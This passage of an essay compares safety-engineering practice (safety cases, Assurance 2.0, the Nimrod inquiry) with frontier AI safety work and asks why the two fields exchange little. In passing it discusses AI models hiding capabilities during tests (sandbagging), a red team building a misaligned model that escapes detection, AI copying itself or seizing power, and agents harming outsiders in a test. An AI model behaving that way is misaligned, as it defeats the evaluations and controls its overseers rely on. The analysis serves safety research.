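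(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

The measure is near one for strong evidence for the claim, zero for evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept rough judgments such as "low" or "high" instead of numbers.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. It may be a weakness in the evidence, such as too few tests, or evidence that the claim is false. The team searches for defeaters as it would for hazards, and records each one with its answer. It can also write a *countercase*, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. Some doubts will remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case if people know about them, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about each. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't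 cover doubts that nobody thought of.

### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a compartment with no fire suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, traced the danger to poor design and modifications from the 1960s onwards. The people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case had missed this danger.

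*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to its manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and few knew it existed. The parties signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40 percent of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

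Haddon-Cave concluded that the military had slipped into a culture of "paper safety". Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft wrote enormous documents about it, giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. Authors set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He also warned that elaborate GSN diagrams, some of them yards long, can give false comfort. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a railway inspector called the use of outside consultants "completely ineffective".

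Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted the military to write them in-house, keep them short, involve the people who use the equipment, and rename them "risk cases" to remind everyone not to assume safety.

Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, was harsher in a 2011 paper on safety cases and confirmation bias. She argued that safety cases often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice. According to Habli and colleagues, she thought safety cases might do harm even if they cost nothing.

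Complaints about safety cases have continued. *Misuse of safety cases* (Weits and Stanghellini, 2019) reports that in railway signalling projects, safety management seems to have become the same thing as delivering safety cases. Any later change to the equipment makes the approved document invalid. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. The nuclear regulator, ONR, is revising its guidance after a government taskforce called for a fundamental reset to remove duplication (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

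### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Habli and colleagues looked for research on whether safety cases are effective and judged the evidence to be poor. The main review relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Reports from big projects were little more than detailed anecdotes, and the projects differed too much to compare. A proper experiment would require assuring the same system twice by different methods, which few managers would pay for.

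This gap does not show that safety cases fail. Most safety activities have the same gap, and practitioners are often positive about safety cases. But safety cases take money and attention that engineers could spend on alternatives, such as following detailed rules written for one kind of machine. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with the alternatives, and to find out how safety cases work when they are effective.

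The second question has practical consequences. If safety cases help mainly because writing one by hand forces engineers to understand their system better, automating the work could remove the benefit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool that would update an AI system's safety case automatically after every round of design or testing. This would keep the document current, which the railway engineers would welcome, but nobody would have to think through the argument again.

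### How the method reached frontier AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (March 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The paper draws on British practice and failure modes and effects analysis, and summarises its arguments in GSN. It sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond.

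- *Inability*: the robber is an infant who cannot walk. The AI system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- *Control*: the robber is in jail. The system could cause a catastrophe, but safeguards prevent it.
- *Trustworthiness*: the robber is committed to obeying the law. The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- *Deference*: a trusted security manager says the diamond is safe. Credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe.

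Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their systems became more capable. None of the 16 specific arguments they examined was at once practical, strong and suitable for very powerful systems.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) distinguishes a safety case from a safety framework, which is a company's general policy for all its models. In a safety case, a developer could argue that a particular model stays below the framework's capability thresholds, but would also have to justify those thresholds. The paper's example sets the limit for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. By the zero-failure bound, a developer would need about 30 million years of accident-free use to show from experience alone that the risk is below this limit. The example instead relies on tests showing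 that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm.

AISI made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Its researchers and others have since drafted templates and sketches, including an argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and the control argument that Mylius later analysed with STPA. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their frameworks, and Anthropic has also published three hypothetical sketches for a more dangerous future model. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, quotes a passage in which a red team tests the whole method by trying to build a misaligned model that escapes detection. This test uses the planted-fault idea again, as evidence that a developer's checks work.

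Companies have also published assessments of real models. Anthropic's risk update on Claude Mythos Preview contains some elements of a safety case, but Anthropic presents it as an account of risk.

### Three criticisms from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues think that alignment researchers have kept the name "safety case" but lost much of the method. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues justify safety cases partly by pointing to their use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification no longer applies if AI developers do something quite different. Their logic is sound, but the justification was never very strong, because there is little evidence that safety cases work in those industries. Habli, one of the critics, had already reported this, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge it too.

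Engineers should begin a safety case before they build the system. MOD's *Safety Cases During the Project Life Cycle* (2011) has project teams outline one at the concept stage, when they have little technical data. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers mostly wait until a model exists and then ask whether anyone can find something wrong with it. They write that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test.

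The two founding papers largely support this. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions, including internal use, and say only that their framework could be adapted to training decisions. But they want auditors to keep checking after release and to withdraw approval if the argument no longer holds. Buhl and colleagues also use deployment as their main example, but they mention training decisions and note that some developers in other industries begin the safety case before the system exists.

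Much of an AI developer's safety argument has to come late because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover many of a model's abilities after training, whereas the designer of a brake decides what it will do. But developers do choose the training data, and they could record why they removed some of it. Safety engineers don't always follow their own principle of developing the argument during design either. The Nimrod's safety case came decades after the aircraft was designed, and Bloomfield and Rushby observed in 2020 that assurance generally comes after the "real work" of design.

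*Evidence in place of argument.* The template for cyberattacks that Goemans and colleagues published in 2024 includes the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that evidence supports this one claim directly, with no argument in between. A claim this broad does need explaining, since the system's failure on a test might only mean that the testers chose the wrong task. But in any safety case, evidence has to support some claims directly, as it does for the lowest goals in Feakins and colleagues' own GSN example. The template should therefore be judged on whether it breaks the claim into small enough pieces.

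The charge does not apply to the two founding papers. Buhl and colleagues state that a safety case must go beyond collecting information and explain why the evidence is sufficient. Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions that connect a model's test results to what it could do in the world. Lee and colleagues say that even the disputed template explicitly uses claims, arguments and evidence.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that a regulator can hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that industry authorities, including the MOD, had reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

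The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* shows that the MOD rejected the name "risk case" because it thought the change would cause confusion and expected to achieve the same purpose without it. For military aviation, the MOD kept the term "safety case" but accepted Haddon-Cave's definition of a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". The MAA's official manual, *MASSC*, still covers the lessons of the Nimrod case.

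Feakins and colleagues are right that Haddon-Cave proposed a replacement. Clymer and colleagues used his term for something different, a second document written by a rival team. This document closely resembles the countercase in Assurance 2.0, so the idea has support among assurance specialists, regardless of what the MOD thought of the name.

A smaller dispute is about fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn guidelines for safety cases into "hard standards" where they can. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases exist to avoid rigid rules, but they also want industry standards for AI similar to those that define integrity levels. These positions are compatible if a standard sets the target and leaves developers to argue how their systems meet it.

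### Greenblatt's alternative

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) would prefer companies to publish the evidence in a *risk report* rather than a safety case. The report would cover incidents, security failures, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and dangers that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review it and check the company's redactions. The report would not have to state how large the risk is.

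Greenblatt's main worry is that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. The pressure is greater if the company would release the model anyway, which he thinks very likely. Haddon-Cave and Leveson had both described how people go wrong when they start from the conclusion.

Greenblatt also gives the best argument against his own view. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for it. This lack of evidence counts against release if companies have to prove safety, but in favour of release if critics have to prove danger. He agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and nobody would stop them. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about strict safety cases,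 which might require a total chance of existential catastrophe below 0.25 percent over a company's lifetime.

Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already includes collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is therefore criticising bad safety cases. But the Nimrod's safety case was bad even though its field had decades of experience, and AI developers have much less. Greenblatt himself suggests that a developer might include a safety case in the risk report, where outsiders could criticise it. He also wants developers to admit when they can no longer make a convincing safety case.

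Some alignment researchers doubt the comparison with engineering altogether. Aircraft engineers mostly manage a huge number of parts they understand, while a frontier model is a single part that nobody understands well and that may face, or become, an adversary. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. These differences are a good reason not to copy an aircraft's safety case, but they don't rule out structured arguments. In a control argument, for instance, the developer assumes the model will use the best attack it has.

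### Naming the hazards of a general-purpose model

Engineers keep a *hazard log*, a running record of each hazard, its causes, the measures against it and whether any work remains. Readers of the safety case can use the log to trace a claim about a hazard to the action taken on it. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to keep one, because they already publish test results and lists of risks for each model.

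It is hard to decide which harms a safety case for frontier AI should cover. Clymer and colleagues limit theirs to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's badly specified goal counts as a hazard from the start, or only once someone can foresee enough deaths. A flattering chatbot could harm many users psychologically without coming near that threshold. Feakins and colleagues also ask who should decide which harms count, and leave the question open.

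The list of hazards may also be incomplete. In an article that Haddon-Cave recommends, the York researcher Tim Kelly warns against resting a safety case on the statement that the developer has acceptably mitigated "all identified hazards". That statement can be true even if the developer has missed many hazards. Assurance 2.0 would require a side claim that the list is complete. An engineer can support such a claim for a pump with a known purpose, but a model's developer cannot list everything that millions of users will try, and Lee and colleagues note that some behaviour appears only under conditions close to real use. The supplier may also change the model after someone else has built it into a product and written a safety case for the product.

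Developers therefore have to limit each safety case to one danger or one application. Such a case can be useful, as long as nobody reads it as showing that the model is safe in general.

### One claim argued in two ways

Suppose a developer claims of its public chatbot that "this model will not help an untrained person build a biological weapon". "Help" here means substantially more help than the person could get from a library or search engine.

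An inability argument of the kind that Clymer and colleagues describe might run as follows:

1. Experts have listed the ways in which an untrained person might use the model for this purpose.
2. A model that could give enough help would also succeed at a set of harmless test tasks.
3. The model fails those tasks, even after extra training on them.
4. The extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
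5. The model will not gain the ability later, for example through new tools.
6. The experts are about as good at finding ways to misuse the model as the people who might try.

If all six claims are true, the model is too weak to help, whatever it is asked. The tests are only as good as claim 4. Suppose a model without the ability would fail the tasks 95 percent of the time, and a model that has the ability but hides it, or needs better prompting, would fail 40 percent of the time. By the measure in Assurance 2.0, the failed tests then have a weight of about 0.4 as evidence that the model lacks the ability. If extra training cuts the 40 percent to 5 percent, the weight rises to 0.9. These numbers are invented, but extra training did expose the hidden ability of the models in AISI's sandbagging game.

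Feakins and colleagues would organise the argument around the model's whole life:

1. *Development.* The developer removed dangerous material from the training data and trained the model to refuse such requests. The evidence is a record of what it removed and a comparison with a model trained on everything.
2. *Deployment.* Guards block the dangerous answers that the model would still give. The evidence is the share that they miss when experts try to get past them.
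3. *After release.* Staff notice new ways round the safeguards and close them in time. The evidence is a record of past incidents and timed exercises.
4. *Remaining risk.* The hazard log covers every known route to misuse, and a named person has accepted the risk that is left.

| Possible flaw | Inability argument | Whole-life argument |
|---|---|---|
| The model hid its ability during tests | Undermines claim 4 | May go unnoticed, since no claim depends on the model being unable |
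| Experts missed a way to misuse the model | Undermines claims 1 and 6 | Leaves a gap in the hazard log |
| The filter left dangerous material in the training data | Matters only if the tests also missed the resulting ability | Undermines claim 1 |
| Refusal training and guards fail on the same requests | Makes no difference | Undermines claims 1 and 2 together |
| Thieves copy the model and remove its safeguards | Makes little difference, unless they can train it further | Removes the protection in claims 2 and 3 |
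| Users find a new technique after release | Undermines claim 5 | Tests claim 3 |

The inability argument requires the developer to test whether the model can cause harm, but it doesn't explain why the model would lack that ability or provide a second line of defence if the tests were wrong. The whole-life argument does both, but a developer could carry out and record every measure and still have a dangerous model. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be about outcomes rather than the steps the developer took.

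For the strongest models, a developer may no longer have the choice. If it cannot rule out that the model has the ability, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, it has to rely on safeguards. Its safety case will then look more like the second argument, and the most important evidence will be the measured miss rate of the safeguards.

Whichever argument the developer chooses, an outside team could write the countercase and try to show that an untrained person can get the help. The experts in claim 6 work for the developer and may stop once the list looks long enough, but the outside team succeeds only by finding something the experts missed. One confirmed success would refute the claim.

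## Why the two communities have exchanged so little

When alignment researchers work on problems that engineers studied decades earlier, they often don't mention the earlier work. Some engineers, in turn, have written about AI without knowing much about language models. Safety cases are an exception, because AI researchers took the idea from safety engineers and credited them. The two communities have exchanged little partly for practical reasons, such as separate conferences, and partly because they disagree about what AI will become and whether engineering methods can make it safe.

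### How much exchange there is

Nobody seems to have counted citations or joint papers between safety engineering and AI alignment. The nearest study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), instead examines how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within the same group. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels had been random.

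The second result suggests a real but moderate separation. We can learn little about safety engineers from either result, because none of the 12 conferences specialises in their field. Someone could apply the same method to safety engineering and AI alignment by adding conferences on software reliability and system safety.

Another map of co-authorship has the same limitation. For *What holds AI safety together?*, social science doctoral students collected 200 papers they considered the field's canon, by 1,815 authors. Over 95 percent of the authors belong to one connected network, and people who have worked at more than one kind of institution play a large part in connecting it. But the students found the papers through sources such as LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, so safety engineers were unlikely to appear unless alignment researchers already read their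 work. The students considered analysing citations, but decided that joint authorship was easier to interpret.

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by their citation links. They found eight groups related to AI safety, with 15,197 papers in all. Research on testing and verifying machine-learned systems, the topic closest to safety engineering, was mostly in one group of 781 papers. Three other groups dealt with *reward learning*, in which a system learns what its objective should be. This separation suggests that the two topics had relatively few citation links, but topics within a single field can separate in the same way.

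Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They searched two databases in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383. They see AI safety as a natural extension of older work on safe technology, because both deal with problems such as robustness, monitoring and control. However, sharing problems does not show that the two communities have exchanged ideas, and the review does not report how often the papers cite safety engineers. Its largest category covers noisy data and outliers, a topic somewhat removed from most alignment research. They also acknowledge that they left out online forums and most preprints, where much alignment work appears.

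Reference lists are more direct evidence. The main papers on rare model failures, the early papers on shutdown, and AuditBench all cite none of the matching engineering research. A few papers cannot establish a citation rate for a whole field, but their subjects overlap so closely with the older research that one would expect them to cite at least some of it.

### Attempts to connect the fields

The two communities had some awareness of each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a post on safety engineering in 2015, and a commenter on LessWrong has cited the N-version programming experiments. In July 2020, Englander's *Talk* introduced Alignment Forum readers to what he considered a neglected body of research. He kept meeting AI safety researchers who knew the related work in computer science but not the closely related work in safety engineering, which he described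 as a much larger and more established field than AI safety.

A month later, the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) made a similar appeal and recommended a talk by Englander. Francis Rhys Ward, who wrote the post, had worked in York's programme on assuring autonomous systems and was starting a doctorate at Imperial College London. He told engineers about the argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. He told alignment researchers how engineers set safety requirements and collect evidence that a system meets them. As a step towards common ground, he offered DeepMind's division of technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, which would look familiar to an engineer, but he did not identify a particular result that either side could use.

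More contacts followed. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, gave an invited talk on a systems perspective at the AI safety workshop SafeAI (Dobbe 2022). Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a 2023 proposal by Weidinger and colleagues to bring AI safety and AI ethics together within safety engineering. Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety has a chapter on safety engineering, and the doctoral students used the book as one of the reading lists for checking their canon. John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, is listed as an author of the *International AI Safety Report*.

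Joint conferences and doctoral programmes have also appeared since 2024. At the Technical AI Safety Conference in 2026, a speaker used Nancy Leveson's work on system safety to analyse how people might lose control of AI, and later published the talk as *Engineering a Safer World*.

Most of these contacts were introductions or proposals. In fewer cases, researchers in one field used a specific method or result from the other. Mylius did this with STPA, and two groups did it when they repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents.

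### Practical obstacles

Separate venues are an obvious obstacle. At a workshop of a software reliability symposium in São Paulo, Bloomfield and Rushby called on developers to stop trying to align models, but the audience probably included few alignment researchers. Review habits may matter too. A reviewer for a dependability journal would probably notice a missing reference to Littlewood and Strigini, while an alignment researcher can publish a preprint or forum post without that check.

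Alignment researchers sometimes look far outside their field, so separate venues do not fully explain the lack of exchange. Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory to forecast rare behaviour, and Eshra and colleagues took a method from research on engineered structures. Vocabulary may be a larger obstacle. Someone looking for work on rare language model behaviour would probably not search for "ultrahigh dependability". This explanation fits the missing references, but nobody has tested it.

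The price of standards is a weaker explanation. The International Electrotechnical Commission sells IEC 61508, whereas government guidance on safety cases is free. AI researchers adopted safety cases, but Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on biosafety levels instead of the integrity levels in IEC 61508. This fits the price explanation, but it is only one comparison. Price also cannot explain why researchers overlooked free work such as Leveson's 2011 book on system safety, which is open access.

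Fees can also discourage people from helping to write standards. In a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a veteran of standards committees complains that Germany's standards body charges experts to take part (Ladkin, 2024, *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*). He would rather be paid for his expertise. An AI researcher with no career in standards would have even less reason to pay.

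The idea that funding kept the two communities apart is mostly a guess. Roytburg and Miller say that separate funding helps sustain the divide between AI safety and ethics, but they did not measure its effect. Some safety engineers at York work in a centre supported by Lloyd's Register Foundation, while AI safety has been strongly influenced by effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. To show that funding kept the fields apart, researchers would have to trace grants and find out whether funders encouraged or discouraged joint work.

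The speed of AI development has made it harder for engineers to give AI developers timely rules. McDermid and colleagues explain that traditional safety work concentrates on the decision to put a system into service and gives later updates less scrutiny. AI models change much faster than traditional systems, and users can adapt them after release. Standards bodies spent years on a technical report about AI and functional safety, which they published in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. The report sets no requirements, and a follow-up that would set them was still in preparation when Ladkin wrote in August 2024.

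But speed explains the lack of current standards better than it explains the neglect of old research. Knight and Leveson published their experiment in 1986, and alignment researchers could have used it at any time since.

### Different systems in mind

The best-supported explanation is that the two communities were thinking about different machines. Safety engineers usually deal with a product with a known purpose and environment. Many early alignment researchers studied hypothetical agents far more capable than anything that existed, so engineers had no product to assess.

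When a colleague complained that AI companies were ignoring 50 years of work on safety-critical systems, Ladkin replied that car makers and other engineering companies were also putting AI into safety-related products. He worried that people with little background in computer science had begun lecturing on AI and functional safety. Of the people he knew who worked on the new standards, perhaps one or two had any experience of AI before they started.

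Ladkin wrote that many of his colleagues could not tell a large language model from the neural networks that NASA had demonstrated in adaptive flight control. The two need quite different safety arguments because a flight controller has a narrow task and measurable limits, while a language model answers questions on almost any subject. Ladkin also thought that the technical report's description of an AI component did not match the design of AI-assisted control systems. That would be a serious problem even for engineers who never work with language models. His account covers only the people he knows, but he has spent years on standards committees and was criticising his own community.

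The timing of the exchanges also supports this explanation. Most of the concrete borrowing came after 2022, when language models had become widely used products. Engineers then had something to assess, and AI developers had to decide whether to release it. But governments also began to set up AI safety institutes in this period, so new institutions and public concern could partly explain the growth.

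Some ideas can transfer between the two fields even though their subjects differ. The calculation of how many tests are needed to support a claim works for any system with a failure rate. McDermid and colleagues also suggest that developers could learn from *Safety-II*, which studies how people keep a system safe by adapting to unexpected events, whereas traditional safety work focuses mainly on failures. Developers also have to deal with uses they did not foresee, so Safety-II may suit them better than an approach that assumes a fixed design.

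### Byrnes and Achiam on specifications

Alignment researchers disagree about whether engineering practice applies to general AI. Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that people worried about existential risk had made a very foolish mistake by rejecting safety practices from other fields. He counted himself among them. In 2022 he called for a specification of AI behaviour, perhaps hundreds of pages long, describing how a system should act in various applications and how much error was acceptable.

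Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, drawing on experience that is unusual for an alignment researcher. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues worked on missile guidance and on a sensor for a spacecraft that would enter the sun's outer atmosphere. He did not do high-reliability engineering himself, but he saw how it was done.

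Byrnes explains that the engineers knew exactly what a device had to do and what conditions it would face. They understood it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They then tested it, both to see if it passed and to collect measurements they could compare with their predictions. A surprising measurement might reveal a gap in their understanding even if the device passed.

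Byrnes thinks the first step fails for artificial general intelligence (AGI). His example is an AI that founds and runs a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. An AI that invented such a business would be valuable because it worked out what to do without being told.

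One obvious reply is to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable AI would find loopholes in such a list if it followed only the letter, and would not need a long list if it reliably followed the spirit. The second claim goes too far, because a well-meaning system may still need to know which of several reasonable rules people have chosen. For example, an honest newcomer cannot deduce whether a country drives on the left or the right. But Byrnes is concerned with making the system want to follow the rules, which a detailed list cannot do by itself.

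Byrnes still considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum, even though he does not know how to apply them. The spacecraft sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere. Likewise, the first time AI systems can seize power irreversibly, they must not choose to do so. He expects any useful specification to describe an AI's motives rather than its individual actions, and doubts that companies are able or willing to do the work.

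Readers of the post raised several objections:

- *Developers already write specifications.* One commenter noted that companies write long documents on how their chatbots should behave, and that these grow as models become more capable. This supports Achiam as far as current models are concerned. OpenAI's version contains objectives, rules and default behaviours, according to McDermid and colleagues, but Achiam had also wanted tolerances for error.
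- *Start with smaller tasks.* Another commenter thought engineers could make an AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, much as vehicle engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes replied that a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track might fail in cold rain. He distinguished *reliability* in familiar conditions from *robustness* when conditions change, and thought language models much better at the first.
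- *Use many AIs.* If 99.9 percent of AIs were aligned, they might keep the rest in check. This is a form of redundancy, so its value depends on whether the AIs fail independently. Copies of one model may share the same fault.
- *Specify dangerous states.* A commenter who knew Leveson's methods suggested describing the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Someone who must keep a device from being struck by lightning can design it to stay indoors during storms. Engineers can do this without listing everything the device should do, but they still need some way to recognise and prevent the dangerous states.
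- *Build a simple switch.* Engineers could understand and test a device that cuts power to a data centre even if they did not understand the AI inside it. The switch would work only if someone used it in time and the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere.

The last two suggestions are more practical than a complete specification, and developers could start on both now. They reduce the danger but don't reveal what a capable AI is trying to do, so they address only part of Byrnes's concern.

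Another commenter, with experience of large computer systems, said that each further step in reliability beyond about 99.9 percent had been much more expensive and had meant leaving out features and making changes more slowly. A company that voluntarily worked this way might lose to one that did not. This is a plausible reason for AI companies to avoid demanding engineering standards even if they know about them.

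### Aligning models or engineering systems

Bloomfield and Rushby, who called the alignment of opaque AI systems intractable in an October 2025 paper, recommend a different approach for each kind of system. In a self-driving car, conventional engineering surrounds the AI components, and ordinary software may be able to check those components. If an AI system has one purpose, such as planning deliveries, engineers can still identify the possible harms and work out how dependable each part must be. A product that mostly wraps a language model is harder, and its developers tend to put the safeguards inside the model. General assistants are harder still because users often cannot define a correct answer in advance.

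Bloomfield and Rushby argue that training cannot make a language model dependable, because it has a huge number of individually rare faults. Developers can correct the faults they see, but many others remain. This is a good reason to doubt that training alone could produce the very low failure rates expected in aircraft, but a weaker reason to give up on alignment. Training can make harmful behaviour much less common, even if developers cannot show that it has become rare enough.

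The proposed alternative also depends partly on alignment, because the guard for a language model is often another AI, and someone has to make sure that it does what its operators intend. Engineering the surrounding system can reduce how much people have to trust any one model, but it cannot remove the need for trust when the checks require judgment.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. Following Leveson, he distinguishes reliability, which a component can have by itself, from safety, which depends on the whole system and the people around it. A highly accurate face recognition program can do harm if an authority uses it to persecute a minority, and pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because they get updated measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

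These examples show that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Work on the model is still useful, because a model can create dangers that the surrounding system cannot control. For example, a thief who copies its weights can run it without the original developer's filters and procedures.

Dobbe also warns of the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can design, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should or should not do. He thinks general-purpose AI takes this problem to an extreme, and recommends simpler systems where safety is critical. Byrnes agrees that nobody can specify or understand a general AI well enough, but expects companies to build one anyway because it would be so profitable. Their dispute is therefore more about whether people will refrain from using systems they do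 not understand than about engineering.

### Existential risk and mutual dismissal

Bloomfield and Rushby called the focus on existential risk a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture, meaning it serves the industry regulators are supposed to control. They thought AGI was remote because the technology of the time was far from "real intelligence". They also argued that humanity's power comes more from cooperation, society and culture than from intelligence, and that people would fight a hostile AI by means outside the system, such as coordinated destruction.

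AI progress in 2026 has made "remote" hard to defend. In AISI's July test, agents took actions against real outsiders, and some reused accounts that an earlier agent had set up. This was a crude form of cooperation, and Bloomfield and Rushby think cooperation gives people their power. Their advice to put external checks around AI does not depend on their forecast, and good checks become more urgent if powerful systems arrive sooner than they expected.

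Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest that a narrow focus on existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may create resistance among people who reject predictions of existential risk. Their review does not test this, but Bloomfield and Rushby's reaction shows that the resistance exists. Disagreement about existential risk probably makes cooperation less pleasant and less common, but it has not prevented it. Clymer and colleagues adopted safety cases specifically to deal with catastrophes, and Achiam wanted engineering practices because of existential risk.

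In 2026, a systems safety engineer who also works on existential risk from AI said that many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is and assume that their methods will transfer easily, while others do not accept that AI poses a serious risk at all. The engineer said that alignment researchers are right to reject this assumption, but that some then dismiss everything engineers know about assurance and organisations. The engineer had spoken to AI organisations and found them sceptical that system safety could add much to techniques from computer science.

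This is one person's experience, but it agrees with Ladkin's complaint about engineers and Englander's about alignment researchers. It also gives an example of knowledge the two sides share without realising it. When the engineer's team defined the conditions in which an autonomous machine could operate, they had to imagine a clever child who took every instruction literally and looked for its limits. They were guarding against specification gaming, though they did not use the term.

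### The meaning of "safety"

The two communities also disagree about who has stretched the word "safety". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) applies the psychologist Nick Haslam's theory that concepts related to harm tend to expand. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. People now also use the word for behaviour online and among adults at work, which is *horizontal* creep into new kinds of cases. They may also use it for a single act or unintended harm, which is *vertical* creep towards milder cases.

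Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, where safety usually means freedom from unacceptable risk to people's health, property or the environment. They find that in discussions of AI this meaning has crept horizontally to include social injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include effects on mood and emotional wellbeing. They see advantages in this, because a developer who considers more kinds of harm may find dangers that a traditional assessment would miss, and a safety case has to state more clearly which harms it covers.

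If safety is defined broadly, one field may become responsible for almost everything. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". A broad definition can also help companies present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety, a practice known as *safetywashing*. In *AI Safety Navigating the Expanding Landscape of Potential Harms*, published in a newsletter for specialists in safety-critical systems, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether their profession could realistically take on so many new harms.

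Concept creep describes the present confusion well, but it may be wrong about the history. Fearnley and Habli support it with selected papers and policy documents, but they do not measure how usage changed over time. They also assume that AI researchers began with the engineers' meaning of "safety" and widened it. Roytburg and Miller instead trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were concerned with existential risk from the start. On that account, a second community adopted the word "safety" for its own purposes. The early papers on shutdown fit this account better, since they dealt with very capable future agents and did not build on safety engineering.

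Khlaaf makes the more serious accusation that AI companies have adopted the language of safety engineering without accepting its discipline. She has good evidence that companies changed the meaning of some terms, such as "red teaming", but it is harder to show that they did so to gain undeserved trust. Researchers who borrowed safety cases cited the standards they came from, and Anthropic said where it got the idea for its AI Safety Levels. These citations do not settle the matter, because a company can credit a source and still profit from the reputation of a borrowed word. Internal documents or testimony about why companies chose particular terms would be better evidence.
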